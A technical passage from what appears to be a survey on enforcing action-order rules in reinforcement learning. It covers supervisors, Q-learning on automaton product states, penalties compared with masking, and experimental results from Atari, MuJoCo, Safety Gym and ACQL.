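Later work on related methods has mostly aimed for the best policy that obeys the rule. Goodall and Belardinelli give a theorem that Q-values learned on product states converge to the best values available with the actions the shield allows. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) treat the safety filter, which replaces unsafe actions, as part of the environment. They prove that an algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted tasks also converges in this filtered environment. If the filter intervenes only when necessary, an optimal policy for the filtered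 task earns as much as the best safe policy.

Oh and colleagues say this shows that filtering does not degrade long-run performance. They compare against the best safe policy, so a filtered agent could still perform much worse than the unconstrained optimum. In their experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, they observed no violations during training, and the filtered agents ended up performing as well as or better than unfiltered ones. Their filter uses only the current state, so it would also need the state of *H* to enforce an order of actions.

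## Learning the best policy that obeys the rule

When a rule is permanent, an agent that learns unconstrained Q-values and relies on a supervisor to block forbidden actions can earn much less reward than the best policy that obeys the rule. Its Q-values don't account for the blocks, so a block may force it into a move that sharply lowers its reward.

A small task with three actions and no discounting shows the problem. The agent starts in *s*₀ and always reaches the goal in two steps. The table gives each action's reward and next state.

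| State | Right (*r*) | Up (*u*) | Down (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₀ | −1, to *s*₁ | −5, to *s*₁ | −2, to *s*₂ |
| *s*₁ | −1, to the goal | −10, to the goal | −10, to the goal |
| *s*₂ | −1, to the goal | −10, to the goal | −10, to the goal |

The rule forbids two right moves in a row. Without it, the best route is *rr*, with a total of −2, and the Q-values in *s*₀ are −2 for right, −3 for down and −6 for up. An agent that follows these values under a supervisor goes right first. The supervisor then disables *r* in *s*₁, so the agent has to take a move with reward −10, for a total of −11. Going down first and then right from *s*₂ would have given −3, the best total the rule allows.

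The rule covers this environment, since the agent can try *r* in *s*₁ after going up. The agent therefore learns the correct unconstrained values, but acting on them takes it along a poor route. An agent that picks at random among the enabled actions averages about −10.7, slightly better than this agent's −11. The loss can be arbitrarily large. If the moves with reward −10 had reward −1,000 instead, the Q-values in *s*₀ would stay the same, but the agent's total would fall to −1,001 while the best permitted total stayed at −3.

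### Q-learning on the product

To find the constrained optimum, the agent keeps a separate Q-value for each action in each pair (*h*, *s*), where *h* is the state of the specification automaton *H* and *s* is the state of the environment. After action *a*, *H* moves to *h′* = δ*_H*(*h*, *a*), and the agent makes the update

$$Q((h,s),a) \leftarrow Q((h,s),a) + \alpha\Big[R + \gamma \max_{b\ \text{enabled in}\ h'} Q((h',s'),b) - Q((h,s),a)\Big].$$

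There is no future reward at the goal, so 0 replaces the maximum. In the example, *H* is in state 1 after a right move and in state 0 otherwise. The agent can reach four pairs before the goal.

| State of *H* | State of the environment | *r* | *u* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *s*₀ | −11 | −6 | −3 |
| 1 | *s*₁, reached by *r* | disabled | −10 | −10 |
| 0 | *s*₁, reached by *u* | −1 | −10 | −10 |
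| 0 | *s*₂ | −1 | −10 | −10 |

The value of going right from *s*₀ is now −1 − 10 = −11, so the agent goes down and earns −3.

Separate values are not enough if the maximum still includes disabled actions. Suppose every Q-value starts at 0. The agent never takes *r* in *s*₁ after a right move, so that Q-value stays at 0, and the value of going right from *s*₀ converges to −1. The agent then goes right every time and earns −11.

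#### Why the pairs restore the Markov property

Under the rule, the environment's state alone does not determine what the agent can still earn. From *s*₁ it can earn −1 if it arrived by going up, but only −10 if it arrived by going right. The pair contains the missing information. Its transition probabilities are

$$P\big((h',s')\mid(h,s),a\big)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } h'=\delta_H(h,a),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

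The reward depends on *s* and *a*, and *h* determines which actions are enabled, so the pairs (*s*, *h*) form an ordinary Markov decision process in which some actions are unavailable in some states. A policy that uses only the current pair can therefore do as well as one that uses the whole run.

The usual convergence theorem for Q-learning applies to this process. To find the constrained optimum, the agent has to keep trying every enabled action in every pair it can reach, but it doesn't need to try disabled ones.

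On the 4-by-4 grid, the product values also break misleading ties. After one down move, the agent is in cell 4, where the unconstrained values of going right and going down are both 6.56. On the product, right keeps its value of 6.56, but down drops to 5.90, because a second down move leaves only one more to separate the three right moves, and the agent has to waste a step. With the product values, an agent that breaks ties in favour of *d* takes the six-move route *drdrdr* instead of the eight-move route *dddrdrdr*.

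### The cost in table size

If *H* has *m* states, the Q-table can be up to *m* times as large. In the three-state example it grows from 9 entries to 11. On the grid it grows from 60 to 93, because the agent can be in any of the 15 non-goal cells with all four actions enabled, and in 11 of them with only three enabled. The agent learns each entry from separate visits, so a larger table usually takes longer to learn.

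The running rule doesn't need the larger table. The next state of *H* depends only on the action the agent has just taken, because *r* always leads to state 1 and every other action leads to state 0. The state of *H* before an action therefore doesn't affect what can happen after it. The agent can keep one Q-value for each environment state and action, as long as it masks disabled actions both when it chooses an action and when it takes the maximum. In the example, the original nine entries are enough, and the Q-values in *s*₀ are −11, −6 and −3. The same method works for any rule that only restricts which action may directly follow which.

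It fails when *H* has to record more than the last action, because the same move can then have different values, which a single entry cannot represent. Suppose the agent may go right at most three times on the grid, and it is about to go down from cell 1. If it has gone right once, it still has the two right moves it needs, and going down is worth 6.56. If it arrived by *rlr*, it has only one right move left and can never reach the goal, so going down is worth 0.

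The number of states also depends on how the designer encodes the history. In *Hybrid Offline Passive Grammatical Inference and Online Planning for Non-Markovian Tasks*, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues compare Q-learning on a product with Q-learning that adds one bit to the state for each event the agent has encountered. In one task, the agent must collect four items in a fixed order. Four bits have 16 combinations, while an automaton that counts progress through the order needs only five states. The product method earned more reward per episode on both gridworlds, but it also had information the other agent lacked, because it learned its automaton from recorded successes and failures.

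#### Reusing one step for several pairs

*Reward Machines* (2020) describes a way to reduce the extra experience needed to learn on a product. After each real step, the agent calculates what would have happened if the automaton had been in each of its other states, and learns from those imagined steps too. This works because the automaton's transitions are known and its state does not affect the environment's response.

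Suppose the agent goes up to *s*₁ and then down, and receives a penalty of 10. It can use the same result to update the value of going down from *s*₁ after a right move. With a blocking rule, it skips any pair in which the action is disabled. Under a ten-step recharging deadline, for which *H* has ten states, the agent can make ten updates from one *recharge* action. The method needs more computation per step but no extra steps in the environment, and with Q-learning it still converges to an optimal policy.

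### Penalties instead of blocks

A designer can instead leave every action enabled and subtract a penalty *c* when the agent breaks the rule. In the example, the return for *rr* is then −2 − *c*, compared with −3 for the best permitted route. If *c* is below 1, the optimal policy breaks the rule. To choose the smallest sufficient penalty, the designer has to know how much the agent could gain from a violation, which may require solving the task first.

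A very large penalty makes this calculation unnecessary, but the agent can only discover the penalty by breaking the rule. After that, random exploration still causes occasional violations.

*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for State Avoidance in Discrete Event Systems* uses a penalty of 1,000 for entering an undesirable state. After 10,000 training episodes, the Q-value of the choice that risks entering it had fallen from 0 to −628. The agent had to enter the state during training to learn this value.

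Masking makes such penalties unnecessary, as *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) points out for sorting cars in a paint shop. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) reports an experiment by Huang and colleagues with real-time strategy games, in which agents trained more efficiently with masking than with penalties, and masking scaled better as the number of actions grew. The masks removed irrelevant actions rather than enforcing an order.

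Penalties suit rules that the agent should usually obey but may break, such as a delivery deadline when a late delivery is better than none. They also train the agent to avoid violations, so it can keep obeying the rule after training without a supervisor.

#### Reward machines and restraining bolts

A reward machine can penalize a forbidden sequence or end the episode, but it doesn't stop the agent from completing the sequence. Ending the episode deters the agent only if it would have received more reward by continuing.

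De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, consider an authority that imposes rules on a learning agent through a "restraining bolt", a term from science fiction. The authority and the agent may observe different features of the same world, so the agent doesn't need to perceive everything the rules refer to. The bolt shapes the agent's goals so that the agent learns to conform to the rules "as much as possible". This guarantee is weaker than a supervisor's, which applies from the first action.

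#### Learning which actions to exclude

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, combine a product with a learned safety test. Their method, ACQL, translates a temporal-logic specification into an automaton and learns two functions on the product. One estimates future reward. The other estimates the lowest safety reading on the rest of the run, where a reading is negative if the agent violates the specification and positive otherwise. The agent then chooses

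$$\pi(h,s)=\arg\max_{a\,:\,Q_{\text{safe}}((h,s),a)>0} Q_{\text{reward}}((h,s),a).$$

This has the same form as a maximum over enabled actions, but the agent has to learn which actions to exclude. It can break the rule during training, because its early estimates can be wrong and it collects experience with an ε-greedy version of the policy. For finite tasks, Manganaris and colleagues prove that both functions converge to their optimal values if the learning rates meet certain conditions. The final policy then avoids all violations if that is possible.

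Goodall and Belardinelli correctly observe that ACQL gives no explicit safety guarantee during learning. ACQL keeps the safety signal separate from the reward, although they describe it as using penalties.

| Method | Obeys the rule during training? | Obeys the rule at convergence? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor with unconstrained Q-values | Yes | Yes, while the supervisor remains, but possibly with a poor return |
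| Supervisor with Q-learning on the product | Yes | Yes, with the best permitted return |
| Reward machine that penalises violations | Not guaranteed | Only if the penalty is large enough |
| Restraining bolt | Not guaranteed | As far as possible |
| ACQL | Not guaranteed | Yes, if possible |

The entries for the two supervisors assume that they can block every action the rule forbids and that *H* has no dead ends.

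### Rules about action order in video games

Quint and colleagues ran an early large test of automaton-based rules in 2019 and revised the paper in 2020. They trained agents on three Atari games with a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table. The network also received the state of *H*, so its Q-values could depend on the agent's recent actions. Each agent trained for 10 million steps and was then evaluated for 100,000.

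Quint and colleagues tested their rules forbidding back-and-forth dithering and four moves in a row in the same direction. They blocked violations during training, evaluation or both. The table gives the average score per episode, with violations per 100 steps in brackets. There were no violations when blocking was on during evaluation.

| Game and rule | No rule | Blocked in both | Blocked in evaluation only | Blocked in training only |
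|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, repeated moves | 272 (13.59) | 302 | 315 | 320 (0.09) |
| Breakout, dithering | 272 (0.12) | 295 | 275 | 277 (0.007) |
| Seaquest, repeated moves | 2,250 (9.74) | 1,927 | 1,896 | 1,900 (8.30) |
| Seaquest, dithering | 2,250 (1.61) | 2,285 | 2,268 | 2,256 (0.01) |
| Space Invaders, repeated moves | 605 (10.88) | 587 | 583 | 583 (14.62) |
| Space Invaders, dithering | 605 (0.53) | 627 | 627 | 624 (0.008) |

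The comparison between blocking in both phases and blocking only in evaluation most closely matches the −3 and −11 in the small example. Agents that trained under the rule scored higher in five of the six cases, once by less than a point. No difference exceeded the larger of the two reported spreads, and Quint and colleagues describe only a slight trend. One likely reason for the small differences is that a player can often make a blocked move a step later without losing many points.

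The training method may also have reduced the benefit. Quint and colleagues describe a change to how the agent chooses actions, but not to the maximum in the update. The update may therefore have used the network's value estimates for actions that the agent never tried in those states of *H*. Such estimates could also explain why, in Space Invaders, agents trained under the rule against repeated moves broke it more often once the blocks were gone than agents trained without it.

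Two other rules were about tactics. In Breakout, the paddle had to stay within ten pixels of the ball. Blocking in both training and evaluation reduced the score to 218, and Quint and colleagues concluded that the limit was too strict. In Space Invaders, the player had to dodge nearby bullets. Agents scored 734 with blocking only in training and 614 with blocking in both phases. But the recorded violation rate was zero even without blocking in evaluation, so blocking there is unlikely to explain the gap.

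#### Soft penalties in the same study

Quint and colleagues also tried penalising violations instead of blocking them. With the settings that minimised violations, the rate of repeated moves fell from 13.59 to 0.45 per 100 steps in Breakout, from 9.74 to 2.71 in Seaquest and from 10.88 to 5.39 in Space Invaders. Penalties worked better against dithering, reducing it to 0.08 per 100 steps in Seaquest and to less than 0.01 in the other two games.

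The size of the penalty mattered in the MuJoCo physics simulator, where Quint and colleagues tested penalties but not blocks. The rule forbade a simulated running robot called Half Cheetah from dithering any of its six joints. Without a penalty, the robot earned a return of 1,555 per episode and broke the rule 83 times. A moderate penalty raised the return to 2,524 and reduced violations to 62. The largest penalty reduced violations to 17, but the return fell to 639. Discouraging dithering may have helped the robot run, but none of the penalties tested both preserved this benefit and prevented most violations.

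#### Distance to hazards in Safety Gym

In the Safety Gym tests, a robot must not touch a hazard, and the automaton tracks the robot's distance from the nearest hazard on a ten-level scale. The automaton's letters therefore describe the robot's surroundings rather than its actions, so these results provide little evidence about rules on action order.

Quint and colleagues compared two agents, only one of which received the automaton's state. Both used the same learning algorithm, which automatically adjusts a penalty to keep violations below a limit. The table shows results for four of the 12 tasks, with all figures relative to an agent trained without constraints.

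| Task | Return, with → without automaton state | Violations, with → without automaton state |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal1 | 0.750 → 0.918 | 0.427 → 0.925 |
| Point-Push2 | 0.938 → 0.670 | 0.173 → 0.295 |
| Car-Push2 | 0.256 → 0.025 | 0.086 → 0.115 |
| Car-Button2 | 0.031 → 0.009 | 0.147 → 0.009 |

Giving the agent the automaton's state more than halved violations on Point-Goal1 but also lowered the return. On Car-Button2, the agent with the automaton's state had far more violations than the one without it, but neither earned more than about 3% of the unconstrained return, and an agent that barely attempts its task can easily avoid hazards.

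At the end of training, the agent with the automaton's state had fewer violations on nine tasks and a higher return on seven. Quint and colleagues write that it strictly dominated the other agent on six tasks, meaning that it was no worse on either cost or return and better on at least one. Their table supports a count of six if cost means violations accumulated over all of training, but four if it means violations at the end of training. The benefit was clearest during training, when this agent accumulated fewer violations on 11 of the 12 tasks.

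### What later experiments add

The ACQL experiments compare a learned safety test with penalizing violations and with ending the run when one occurs. Manganaris and colleagues trained three simulated robots: a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". For comparison, they used the Logical Options Framework, which subtracted 1,000 from the reward for each unsafe step, and a method that used a reward machine and ended the run at a violation. The table gives success rates in per cent for the robots in the order listed above.

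| Task | ACQL | Penalty of 1,000 | Run ends at a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 83.8 / 100 / 98.8 | 98.8 / 98.8 / 91.2 | 0 / 0 / 1.2 |
| Two goals in any order | 98.8 / 92.5 / 98.8 | 100 / 92.5 / 76.2 | 61.3 / 0 / 2.5 |
| One goal, with a region to avoid | 100 / 95.0 / 85.0 | 0 / 15.0 / 8.8 | 3.8 / 2.5 / 3.8 |
| Region unsafe until the first goal | 60.0 / 97.5 / 87.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2.5 / 0 / 0 |
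| Endless loop, with a region to avoid | 62.5 / 82.5 / 77.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The penalty method did well on the two tasks without a safety rule but almost always failed on the three with one. This is good evidence that its penalty did not produce safe behaviour that also completed the task. The reward-machine method mostly failed even without a safety rule, so its results are weak evidence about whether ending runs deters the agent from breaking the rule.

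The success rates reported for ACQL combine safety with reaching the goals, so they don't establish Manganaris and colleagues' claim that it remained consistently safe on all tasks. On the fourth task, the point mass had a mean success rate of 60% over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points. These figures imply that three runs always succeeded and two never did.

In another test, Manganaris and colleagues replaced ACQL's worst future safety reading with a discounted sum of violation costs, and the success rate on tasks with safety rules fell from 75% to 5%. They argue that predicting whether a run will ever become unsafe is easier than predicting the total cost of its violations. The designer of a supervisor for action order does not face this prediction problem, because *H* already determines which next actions would break the rule.
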